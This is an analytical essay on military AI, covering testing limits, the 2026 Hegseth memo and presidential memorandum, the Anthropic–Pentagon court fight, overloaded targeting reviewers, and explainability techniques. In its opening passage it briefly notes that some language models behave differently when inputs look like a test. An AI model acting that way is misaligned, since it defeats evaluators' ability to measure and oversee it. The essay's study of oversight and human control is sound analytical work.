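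An enemy can deliberately change how often a model meets the cases it fails on. Suppose that a camouflage pattern always fools a launcher detector but appears in only one trial in 1,000. The measured failure rate is then 0.1%, which is correct for the average case. An enemy who discovers the pattern can paint it on every launcher and raise the rate to nearly 100% without any change to the model. Another problem is that some language models behave differently when their inputs look like a test.

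Performance on rare events is even harder to test, because testers may never find enough cases. Probasco and colleagues estimate that there are at most hundreds of recorded uprisings that a model could learn from to predict the next one. Even 300 would be too few to establish a low failure rate, and uprisings in different countries and decades can hardly be treated as repeated trials of the same thing. Some uncertainty would remain even with unlimited data, just as someone who has tossed a fair coin enough times to be sure that heads comes up half the time still doesn't know how the next toss will land.

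People who favour testing can reply that these problems call for more testing, including after deployment. Testers can play the enemy and search for the camouflage pattern before the enemy does, though they cannot prove they have found every pattern that works. Probasco and colleagues want commanders to set conditions for using a system and to withdraw it when the situation changes. Operators would study it, practise with it and, where lives are at stake, pass an exam. Units would recertify frequently, because the environment keeps changing. Each unit would also have an AI safety officer, who would record incidents.

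Some who hold this view would restrict language models to a defined set of tasks. Some early products looked more like an all-purpose "battle buddy" that could identify enemy units, propose plans and send commands to a drone. Officers who can ask such a system anything will probably use it for tasks it hasn't been tested on.

For rare events, they suggest changing what the system displays. Instead of "There is a 90% chance of an uprising," it could report that unrest followed within a certain number of weeks in 90% of past cases with the same three warning signs. The analyst can then ask how many cases there were and whether they resemble this one. The change adds no data, but it helps the analyst notice when there are few past cases.

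### When there is no right answer to test against

In *From Reliability to Fit*, Anthony Pfaff (2026) argues that even perfect testing would measure the wrong thing for some systems that commanders now want. Pfaff, who directs a research department at the US Army War College, accepts reliability as the standard for a model that identifies enemy vehicles, because people can check its answers and retrain it. But a plan may fail even if it was the best one available, or succeed through a coincidence that will not recur.

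He uses the economists John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data and computing power help people find, and mysteries, which have no objectively correct answer. The launcher's current location is a puzzle, but how the enemy's leaders will respond if American forces destroy it is closer to a mystery. No set of past answers can show that a model is 98% reliable at such questions.

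Pfaff also warns that reliability can make people careless. He cites John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because operators stop paying attention. Suppose a system errs in 10% of cases and its wary operator catches 80% of the errors. Errors then get through in 2% of cases. If a better system errs in only 3% of cases but its trusting operator catches just 10% of the errors, they get through in 2.7% of cases. The former intelligence official in The Cipher Brief holds that the highest-performing AI is the safest, but in this example that would be true only if the operator stayed alert. Testers can account for this by measuring the operator and the machine together, as Probasco and colleagues recommend.

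Pfaff proposes replacing reliability with "fit" between the operational environment and the whole system of people and machines. Staff would ask whether the system presents the relevant information clearly and for a reasonable amount of effort, and whether it produces plausible explanations of what is happening or only repeats old correlations. They would also ask whether those explanations lead to timely decisions, and whether staff revise the explanations when events prove them wrong. They would repeat the assessment in every decision cycle to notice when their understanding no longer matches the situation.

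Fit covers cases that an error rate cannot, but it is much harder to measure. Pfaff offers no threshold below which a commander should switch the system off, and a confident staff could easily convince itself that the fit is good. He remarks that predators survive without catching all the prey they chase, but a failed hunt only loses the predator a meal, and a targeting error may kill civilians.

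Nobody can verify an enemy's intentions in advance, but people who favour testing can use the many forecasts that have a date attached, such as whether a brigade will cross a river by Friday. Analysts can score hundreds of these and check whether events that a model rated at 70% happened about 70% of the time. That would show whether the model's probabilities are worth considering, but not whether a particular plan is wise.

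Pfaff's test of whether the explanations for a plan are plausible brings back part of the demand for explanation that Wood resisted. These explanations concern the enemy and the situation rather than the network's weights, but a commander who cannot check a plan's outcome in advance has to judge it largely by the reasons offered for it.

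## The view that delay is the greater risk and commanders set the limits

Weighing the reasons for a plan takes time that an enemy may not allow. The current leaders of the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, want to field AI quickly and correct it while it is in use. They hold that commanders, who must obey the law and answer to elected officials, should decide what an AI system may do, rather than the companies that make it.

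### Why waiting may cost more than errors

Suppose the crew of the missile launcher at the edge of the wood can fire and drive off within 20 minutes. If a staff takes 30 minutes to find the launcher, check it and approve a strike, the strike will always come too late, however good the analysis. A staff that does this in 12 minutes will often hit the launcher, even if it makes more mistakes. If the launcher escapes and kills people in a town the next day, the slower process has also led to deaths, though no inquiry is likely to attribute them to the delay.

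The pace of military AI adoption also depends partly on America's competitors. In National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, the White House accuses competitors of using military AI with little regard for human oversight. An army that delays using AI systems until it understands them may have to fight an opponent that adopted them sooner.

People who hold this view think the law has already assigned responsibility. The law of war binds commanders whatever tools their staff use, and they answer to superiors and ultimately to the president. Voters can remove a president but not a software company's executives. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* describes a court brief arguing that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who are accountable in this way.

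Supporters of fast adoption also expect to find faults sooner by using a system than by studying it, because troops meet smoke, jamming and odd camera angles that testers may not have thought to test. This is a fair reply to the problem of unrealistic tests, but it works only when someone notices the fault. If a supply tool sends fuel to the wrong base, staff at the base will report it, but an officer relying on a detector that misses a launcher won't know there is anything to report.

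### The memo of 9 January 2026

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned these arguments into orders in an AI strategy memo from the Department of War (2026). He started seven "pace-setting projects" and gave each six months to produce a first demonstration. One of them, Agent Network, develops AI agents to support decisions from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Another, GenAI.mil, offers leading AI models to the department's three million military and civilian staff. Hegseth also wants suppliers to deliver their latest models within 30 days of public release.

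Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment, which AI researchers use to mean the match between what a system pursues and what people want from it. In that sense, imperfect alignment is an intention gap, and Hegseth is willing to field some systems that have one. But elsewhere in the memo he uses "aligned" to mean administrative agreement, as when he tells officials to align older policies with his orders. If he means that here, he is only refusing to wait until every office agrees. The researchers' meaning seems more natural in a sentence about the risks of AI, but either reading is possible.

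If he does mean the researchers' sense, his claim compares two quantities. Suppose each month of delay costs *D* lives, and a test lasting *m* months would prevent *E* deaths from the system's errors. Testing first then saves lives whenever:

*E* > *m* × *D*

Hegseth does not estimate either quantity, and the answer surely varies from system to system. Both may be small for a tool that summarises supply reports and large for one that ranks targets during a war. A general rule favouring speed is least helpful in the second case.

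The memo sets no error rate that a system must meet before use. It lists "test and evaluation and certification" in a sentence about eliminating blockers. This could mean that Hegseth wants to remove obstacles to testing or that he regards the tests as obstacles, but the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests the second. He also creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board can therefore drop tests that exist only in department policy, but not those that Congress requires.

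The Pentagon does test language models. Judge Rita Lin describes the procedure for Anthropic's Claude in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Before each new model goes into operational use, the department and outside cloud providers try it on prompts that mimic real tasks and compare its answers with baselines and with human responses. The 30-day target leaves little time for this. Testers would have to check 100 trials a day to complete 3,000 independent trials, which would be enough to rule out failure rates above one in 1,000 if none failed. That would be easy for pictures with known labels, but not for intelligence judgements that an expert has to mark one by one.

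Hegseth wants the department to judge systems already in use mainly by how much people use them and by their "mission impact". Usage is a proxy, and the figure would be the same whether an analyst opened a chatbot forty times a day because its answers were right or because it wrote quickly and well. "Mission impact" could take account of errors, but the memo leaves officials to define it.

### Presidential Memorandum 11

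Trump's June memorandum has four "pillars". Under *adoption*, agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the most advanced models without delay. Under *adaptation*, they must use commercial and open-source AI from many suppliers, and customise it or build their own where necessary. *Assurance* covers the qualities required of a system and the powers its supplier is denied. *Accountability* keeps commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use and forbids unlawful surveillance, censorship and ideological bias.

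The memorandum defines the four qualities it requires under assurance. A *reliable* launcher detector performs as required, without failure, under given conditions, and a *robust* one keeps performing when conditions change, such as in fog or snow. *Controllability* is the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct it. *Steerability* is the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues given objectives.

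Steerability sounds close to what Maoz wants, since evidence about a network's internal behaviour would help show what it is pursuing. But an agency could also call a system steerable because it follows instructions in tests. The planner in Maoz's munitions factory example might pass even a strict check, because it pursued exactly the objective it was given, which left out the hospital.

The memorandum's public text never mentions explainability or interpretability, though the classified annex it ordered may go further. The memorandum has stronger testing requirements than Hegseth's memo. It requires rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification, and gave officials 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods. But it replaced a Biden-era memorandum that had several layers of review before deployment, and according to Small Wars Journal (2026), those layers were among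 the things it discarded. Civil liberties groups are more critical. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls the passages on constitutional rights "lip service".

The rules for suppliers are stricter. Agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the memorandum assumes the government will decide which uses are lawful, but does not settle whether a laboratory, the executive, the courts or Congress has the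 last word.

### The targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets, without announcing the change. The document is unclassified but not public. Bloomberg reviewed a copy, and The Straits Times published Bloomberg's account as *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*.

A new chapter on the future of targeting predicts a move from systems in which a person initiates each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". When an officer monitors the system instead of being in the loop, the action goes ahead unless the officer stops it, so an officer who is distracted or unsure in effect approves it. The chapter adds that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

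This forecast does not authorise anyone to field such weapons, which must still pass reviews under the Pentagon's directive on autonomy. The doctrine also requires forces to "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". It says that relying on AI alone poses "serious moral and legal dilemmas" that call for clear ethical guidelines, but it does not supply them. The doctrine does make commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of strikes in their area, whatever automated tools they use.

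Supporters can reconcile the forecast with the warnings by treating monitoring as a form of oversight. The monitor would need the time and information to intervene, which is harder to guarantee as the pace rises. In June the Pentagon announced new AI tools to speed up targeting and said the tools would not select or strike targets autonomously.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

If commanders set the limits, a supplier that sets its own is a problem even when those limits are modest. The longest dispute over this began with a contract for Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the model since 2024, under terms that always banned the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Lin found that the Pentagon had not treated the bans as a security risk. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025,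 an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon demanded the right to put it to "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might do. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and the company feared that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

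Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called the concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until five o'clock on 27 February to accept, or he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. About an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, dismissed the "safety layer" in that agreement as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked.

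The government's best argument is that contractual limits on AI can restrict commanders in battle. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the department would have to call them in real time to seek an exception. A commander under attack cannot wait for a company to respond. Michael also feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, and that the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

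Lin found that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. The two limits existed only as written terms. The government eventually conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

The government therefore treated opacity as a security risk in court, although its own memorandum does not ask for explainability. If nobody can read a network's weights, a buyer cannot inspect it to rule out that the maker trained something unwelcome into it. Appeal judges took up the point in May, when Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. The same worry applies to the language models of the other companies that the Pentagon has since cleared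 for its classified networks. Hegseth's order to write "any lawful use" into every AI contract removes those companies' contractual limits but does not reveal what training has put into their models' weights.

### Two courts, two statutes

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. The first concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition and that the government had unlawfully punished it for its public criticism. She pointed out that Hegseth had threatened days earlier to declare the company essential to national security. A day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here". Lin added that the Pentagon remains free to choose its suppliers.

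The second law is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks and might train it to refuse tasks that the Pentagon considers necessary. The majority saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the law concerns a supplier's actions, not its motives, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that enforces its limits openly and honestly does not pose the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals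 court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The rulings conflict less than they appear to. Anthropic cannot access a deployed model, as Lin found, but it decides how to train the next one, which was Katsas's concern. A department that wants each new model within a month of release will depend on those training decisions every time.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority's reading would presumptively cover every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided, though Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full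 court was likely to rehear the case.

Michael repeated on television that day that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits in Lin's account of the talks.

Those two limits deserve different answers. Whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons is largely a question of fact. Anthropic knows a great deal about how its models fail and the Pentagon knows far more about combat, so joint tests could narrow the disagreement. Tests cannot settle how closely a government may watch its own citizens. Amodei has a point that the law is out of date, but so does Hegseth when he says a company should not update it. Congress could, but until it does, the department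 that wants to use the tool will be the first to interpret what "any lawful use" allows.

### Does speed multiply errors that nobody understands?

Critics of fast adoption object that it spreads mistakes before anyone can explain them. Suppose, for illustration, that a human staff nominates 50 targets a day and gets 4% of them wrong, or two a day. If the staff uses AI to nominate 1,000 a day and gets only 1% wrong, the number of mistakes rises to ten a day even though the error rate has fallen.

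Supporters can answer that mistakes should be compared per target. The human staff would need 20 days to nominate 1,000 targets and would make 40 mistakes, compared with ten mistakes with AI. This is a good answer if commanders would have struck the same 1,000 targets anyway. If they strike many of them only because the list is now so long, the faster pace caused the extra mistakes.

Faster targeting is harder to defend when a model repeats the same fault. Suppose a flaw makes 2% of the model's nominations wrong and the staff takes five days to discover it. At 50 targets a day, the flaw produces five wrong targets. At 1,000 a day, it produces 100, and the staff would have to discover it within six hours to keep the number at five. Faster targeting therefore increases the harm from such flaws unless the staff finds them faster by the same factor.

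Supporters reply that AI can help with that too. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that an automated check against public sites such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review. Such a check might have flagged the school in Minab. A software correction can also reach every headquarters at once, while retraining people takes months.

But an engineer has to know what to correct. Nobody can patch a flaw in Claude as they would in ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a new model, which may have flaws of its own. Commanders can immediately stop using Claude for the affected task, provided someone has noticed the problem. Hegseth's memo calls for feedback "within days not years" and requires monthly reports on how quickly projects deploy, but not on how long they take to find their faults.

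## The view that haste and secrecy defeat human control

Some critics doubt that the people who approve AI recommendations can notice faults in them. Explanations and tests help only if someone can act on them, and that person needs time to check a recommendation, enough authority to refuse it and access to the material behind it. A junior officer with two minutes to decide and no clearance for the original intercepts could have a perfect explanation of why a launcher is on the target list and still have no real choice about approving it.

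### How many minutes a target gets

An invented example shows how quickly the time runs out. Suppose that software proposes 1,000 targets a day, and that 20 reviewers work eight hours each. The time available for each target is:

(20 × 8 × 60) / 1,000 = 9.6 minutes

Even without breaks or meetings, if two people have to review each target separately, each gets 4.8 minutes to look at the pictures, check when they were taken and estimate the harm to civilians nearby. Three minutes spent reading the model's explanation would come out of those 4.8 minutes. A tested error rate doesn't solve the problem either, because the reviewer can't tell from it which nominations are wrong.

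The staff could save time by sorting the nominations. If 900 look routine and get two minutes each, the other 100 can get 78 minutes each, which is enough for serious work. But if the staff sorts by the software's own confidence, its confident errors will get only two minutes. The commander could instead require an hour per target, which would take either 125 reviewers or, with the existing 20, a list of only 160 targets. The 9.6 minutes depend on how many reviewers the commander assigns and how many targets the commander accepts.

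Kane and Chaudhry reported a pace of about a thousand targets a day at the start of the Iran war. The number of reviewers and the share of targets that staff had vetted before the war are not public. Confirming a missile base that has been on file for ten years takes much less time than assessing a truck that appeared this morning, so the pace alone doesn't prove that the approvals were careless. But the strike on the school in Minab showed that old files need checking too.

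### Twenty seconds in Gaza

More is known about how individual reviewers worked in Gaza, because some of them have talked to journalists. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2025) covers three systems that Israel reportedly used there after 7 October 2023. Gospel recommends buildings to strike, Lavender reportedly rates how likely a person is to belong to an armed group, and Where's Daddy alerts officers when a target arrives home. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that his staff used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that software had raised this to 100 a day.

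Most of the detail about Lavender comes from a 2024 investigation by Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. Hill and Gerras (2026), two professors at the US Army War College, quote two users of the system. One said that "the targets never end" and that another 36,000 were always waiting. The other said he spent 20 seconds on each target at his stage of the process and did dozens a day. He felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

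The number of targets seems not to have been the only cause of the second officer's haste, since sixty targets at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes. He may have had other duties, or colleagues may have examined the same targets at another stage. But he may also have stopped looking because nobody expected him to. According to Abraham, the army checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand, found about 90% of them correct and then let officers adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. If the same error rate applied to 36,000 people, 3,600 would be on the list by mistake. This is a difficult case for people who put testing first, because the army reportedly had a measured error rate and used it as a reason to check less.

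The Israeli military rejected this account in April 2024, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its rules require analysts to verify each target independently. Both accounts could be partly true, since what the officers described doing may have differed from the rules the military cited. A log of how long each analyst kept each file open would help settle the dispute, but none is public.

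### What an approval proves

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on the problem, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, on 16 September 2026. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The commission also entered Abraham's investigation into the record.

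The five witnesses were Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch and Joe Chapa of the University of Massachusetts Boston. Amnesty International takes a particularly strict position. Its *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) calls on companies and states to stop providing AI for the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Human Rights Watch has campaigned for more than a decade against removing meaningful human control from decisions to use force, and its *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that armed forces now use AI even to weigh the expected harm to civilians.

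In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, builds on a 2024 essay by Chapa, which argued that officials should stop saying "human in the loop". He gives the example of a car with adaptive cruise control, which keeps its distance from the car ahead. The driver is in the loop if the loop includes steering, but only monitors it if it covers just speed and distance. Officials can describe the same weapon in either way, depending on where they draw the loop. The phrase also sets no minimum for the quality of a person's involvement, so an officer who studies a file for an hour and one who glances at it for 20 seconds are both in the loop. DiNapoli would replace the phrase with a standard of meaningful human control, which the Pentagon would have to secure both when developing a system and when using it.

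Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line* (2026) criticises the assumption that a person who authorises an attack was able to assess whether it was lawful. An article in Small Wars Journal proposes a "time test", under which the armed forces would set realistic standards for how long such an assessment takes. If the standard were 30 minutes, the 20 reviewers in the article's example could approve at most 320 targets a day.

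An approval on its own proves only that an authorised person accepted the recommendation. To show that the person also reviewed it, a record would have to include what was on the screen, how long the reviewer spent and which other sources the reviewer opened. It should also include refusals. Suppose that 3% of nominations are wrong and reviewers catch half of the errors. They should then refuse about 15 nominations in every 1,000, and the chance of 1,000 approvals in a row would be:

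0.985¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000003

A staff that never refuses anything either has far better software than the tests indicated or is hardly checking it.

### Changing the job to fit the pace

Reviewers may stop checking even if no one orders them to. Hill and Gerras, in the War College's online journal War Room, illustrate this with a scene from the sitcom *I Love Lucy*. Lucy and her friend Ethel have to wrap chocolates moving past them on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, they hide the unwrapped ones in their mouths, clothes and hats. The supervisor sees that no unwrapped chocolates have got through and tells a colleague to speed up the belt.

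An officer in this position believes her job is to check each target but knows she isn't doing it. Psychologists call the resulting discomfort cognitive dissonance, and people can reduce it by changing their beliefs or their actions. She might come to believe that the software is so accurate that a glance is enough, or that someone else must already have checked. Her approvals would then feel like proper work, and she would no longer see a reason to complain about the pace.

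Hill and Gerras say more about how people change their behavior. The officer might approve a package of recommendations as if it were one decision, or accept whatever the machine recommends. She might also change the settings without permission, so that the screen shows less information or the software handles more cases automatically. These changes clear the backlog by handing decisions to the machine, though officially she still makes them. Her superiors see an empty queue and, like the supervisor in the chocolate factory, may conclude that she can handle more.

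The prediction is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Hill and Gerras rely on general psychology, a comedy and the two Lavender officers. The officer who called himself a stamp of approval did not believe he was useful, at least by the time he spoke, so his account is better evidence of a change in behaviour than of a change in belief.

Hill and Gerras also conclude that machines that make lethal decisions alone are "probably inevitable", because people slow the system down and then check it badly. Most critics of haste would reject this conclusion. Hill and Gerras suggest that a machine designed to weigh risks to people might choose more compassionately than an officer with an AI adviser. Someone who accepts their account of overloaded reviewers could instead slow the process, giving up some of the speed that the Pentagon's leaders consider essential.

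### The double black box

Legislators, judges and the public have even less access than the reviewers. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls their problem the "double black box" in a 2025 book of that name. In Lawfare's summary, the outer box is the secrecy around national security, and the inner box is an AI system that even its creators may not be able to explain.

A legislator with the right clearance can learn about a secret AI programme but cannot see how its model reaches conclusions. A university researcher who knows how to probe neural networks would not be given access to the programme or the model. Overseers usually depend on insiders to explain a secret programme, but in this case the insiders may not understand how the model reaches its conclusions either.

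*Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of the book, describes how this hampers government lawyers and Congress. The lawyers struggle to trace the data used to train a system, especially if a contractor did the training. Members of Congress may not find out why an AI-powered weapon failed, what part it played in civilian deaths or whether analysts used AI to produce a key intelligence report, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. The mistaken report about the Chinese ship became public only because unnamed sources talked to CNN.

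Sometimes the information may not exist, even in classified form. Hehir writes that when the Department of War was pressed about 2024 strikes in Iraq that reportedly involved AI and killed civilians, it said it could not determine whether AI had played a part. If that is true, a security clearance would not have helped an investigator find out.

Deeks wants Congress to pass a law that restricts high-risk national security AI and keeps AI out of nuclear command and control. Agencies would have to report on such systems much as they now report on covert action. They would also have to notify Congress of certain decisions involving AI, on the model of the War Powers Resolution, which gives a president 48 hours to report sending troops into hostilities. A joint committee on AI would concentrate some of the expertise and attention that Congress now spreads across many committees.

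She also calls for "radical transparency" from the executive branch. The military would explain publicly why it uses AI in its decisions and how it will comply with international law, and perhaps how it tests its data and teaches users not to defer to machines. An expert board with access to classified information would provide a further check.

Patel supports more reporting but doubts that the reporting models for covert operations and troop deployments fit AI. Those are separate events, whereas an AI system that supports a headquarters may run all day. If Congress received a notice about each of 1,000 daily target nominations, its staff would be as overloaded as the reviewers. Monthly totals of nominations, refusals, review times and confirmed errors would be more useful, and a cleared committee could read them without learning any target's location. Patel also worries that public explanations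 will be boilerplate and that legislators lack the expertise to judge technical material.

Deeks acknowledges that Congress may not want the job, because both parties see AI as essential to competition with China. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) report in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that some senators are now trying to restrict how the Pentagon uses AI, but that important gaps remain in the protection of civilians.

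Deeks explores whether technology companies might also act as a check, but Patel finds this unlikely because the companies are pushing for wider military use of AI. Anthropic later tried to hold the Pentagon to two limits, but the Pentagon responded by excluding the company. Patel also suggested publishing summaries of the high-impact AI inventories that a 2024 presidential memorandum required, but President Trump has since replaced that memorandum.

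### Were human staffs any better?

Defenders of AI use can reply that military staffs were hurried and opaque long before AI. The crew of the Vincennes took only minutes to decide to fire on the Iranian airliner. The reasons for a strike may exist only in the commander's memory. Congress has always found it hard to check secret institutions.

This is a fair account of the past, but analysts who spent weeks building the case for a target probably knew its weak points. When software builds the case, a reviewer may see it for the first time when it is finished and have 9.6 minutes to find its flaws. Software could also make those minutes more productive by collecting the maps and checking the dates in advance. But reviewers benefit only if commanders don't use all the time saved to add targets.

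Defenders of AI argue more convincingly that it can improve records. Software can log every source, model version and click, whereas a conversation in an operations room may leave no trace. An investigator could use such a log to discover that an officer had approved 60 targets in 20 minutes, which a signature on paper would not show.

Higher Education Whisperer's *Welcome to the Next War* (2024), a blog post about a lecture by Deeks, goes further, arguing that engineers can build AI systems that explain their decisions. Language models already produce such explanations, but these may not reflect how the models reached their outputs. A log of what people and software did is more reliable, provided someone decides in advance to keep it and lets investigators see it. The Pentagon's answer about the strikes in Iraq suggests that it had no adequate log of them.

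## Can a model's reasons be read?

Even a complete log can't show why a model scored a vehicle as hostile. To find out, researchers can change the inputs and see how the score changes, replace the model with one people can read, study a language model's written explanations, or measure what happens inside the network.

*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) describes a common distinction between explaining a whole model and explaining a single result. An engineer deciding whether to field a launcher detector wants to understand the whole model. An officer using the detector mostly wants to learn quickly why it gave its result for a particular vehicle.

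### Dividing a score among its inputs

Feature attribution splits a model's output into contributions from each input. The best-known version uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings. Each player receives the average amount they add across every order in which the players could join the team. When the formula is applied to a model, the input features are the players and the output is the winnings.

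Suppose a model uses only a vehicle's location and type to produce a "hostile vehicle" score between 0 and 1:

| What the model is given | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.10 |
| Location alone | 0.50 |
| Vehicle type alone | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.90 |

If location comes first, it raises the score by 0.40, from 0.10 to 0.50. If it comes after vehicle type, it raises the score by 0.60, from 0.30 to 0.90. Vehicle type adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes second. The Shapley values are the averages:

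Location: ½(0.40 + 0.60) = 0.50

Vehicle type: ½(0.20 + 0.40) = 0.30

They sum to 0.80, which is the full rise from 0.10 to 0.90. With 20 features there are more than a million combinations to score, so software usually estimates the averages from a sample.

The officer now knows that the score depends more on where the vehicle is than on what it is. The values don't show whether it should. Location would receive 0.50 whether it matters because launchers have fired from that wood before or because the people who labelled the training data marked almost everything in the district as hostile.

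The values also don't show how the features work together. Location alone adds 0.40 and type alone adds 0.20, so the remaining 0.20 appears only when the model has both. Shapley's formula splits that remainder evenly between the two features, so an officer who sees only their two bars can't tell that it exists.

Most models cannot run without input, so engineers calculate the "neither feature" row using a stand-in called a baseline, such as an average vehicle from the training data. If they instead use other vehicles at the same spot, the starting score is 0.50, because the model already treats the location as dangerous. Location then receives 0 and vehicle type receives 0.40, although neither the model nor the vehicle has changed.

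Both results are correct. The average-vehicle baseline suits an officer who asks why the model flagged this vehicle out of everything in the province, while the same-spot baseline suits one who asks why it flagged this vehicle and not the fuel truck beside it. If the screen shows the bars without the baseline, the officer has to guess which comparison they represent.

### Heat maps and the tests they failed

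A saliency map does a similar job for pictures. The simplest kind measures how much the score *s* would change if pixel *xᵢ* became very slightly brighter:

saliency of pixel *i* = |∂*s*/∂*xᵢ*|

The software colours the pixels with the largest values, so the officer sees a warm patch over the part of the picture that affects the score most. A patch over the concrete parking pad is a useful warning. A patch over the launch tube is less reassuring than it looks, because it doesn't show what the network is responding to there, which might be the tube's shape, its shadow or the netting draped over it. The map can also fail to highlight the pixels that matter most, because a very confident network may barely react to small changes in them.

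In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues published sanity checks for these maps. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed what it had learned. A map that depended on that learning should have changed completely. With some popular methods it hardly changed, and the maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in any picture. An officer could therefore see a launcher neatly outlined even though the method would produce much the same outline for an untrained network. Other methods, including the simple one above, passed this check, though passing doesn't prove that a map is right.

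In 2022, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found that different explanation methods often identified different features as important for the same prediction, and that practitioners had no principled way to choose between them. The two baselines above show how explanations can differ even when nobody has made a mistake. Staff who want a target approved could then pick the explanation that suits them best.

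### Asking what would have changed the answer

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have produced a different output. Software usually looks for the smallest such change. If *f* is the model, *x* the original input and *t* the score at which the model raises an alert, the software searches for an input *x′* as close as possible to *x* for which *f*(*x′*) is below *t*.

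Suppose the model in the table raises an alert when the score reaches 0.60. Setting the location to the baseline lowers the score to 0.30, and changing the vehicle to an ordinary type lowers it to 0.50. Either change alone removes the alert, so "it would not have been flagged elsewhere" and "it would not have been flagged if it were a lorry" are both true. An officer who sees only one of these explanations may think it is the whole reason. Which change counts as smaller depends on how somebody decided to compare a kilometre of distance with a difference in vehicle type.

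Counterfactual explanations are harder to use with images. The smallest change that flips a classifier's label may be a scatter of pixel changes too faint to see, and the officer learns nothing about launchers from it. Designers can restrict the search to realistic changes, such as a different season or camera angle, but they have to identify those changes in advance.

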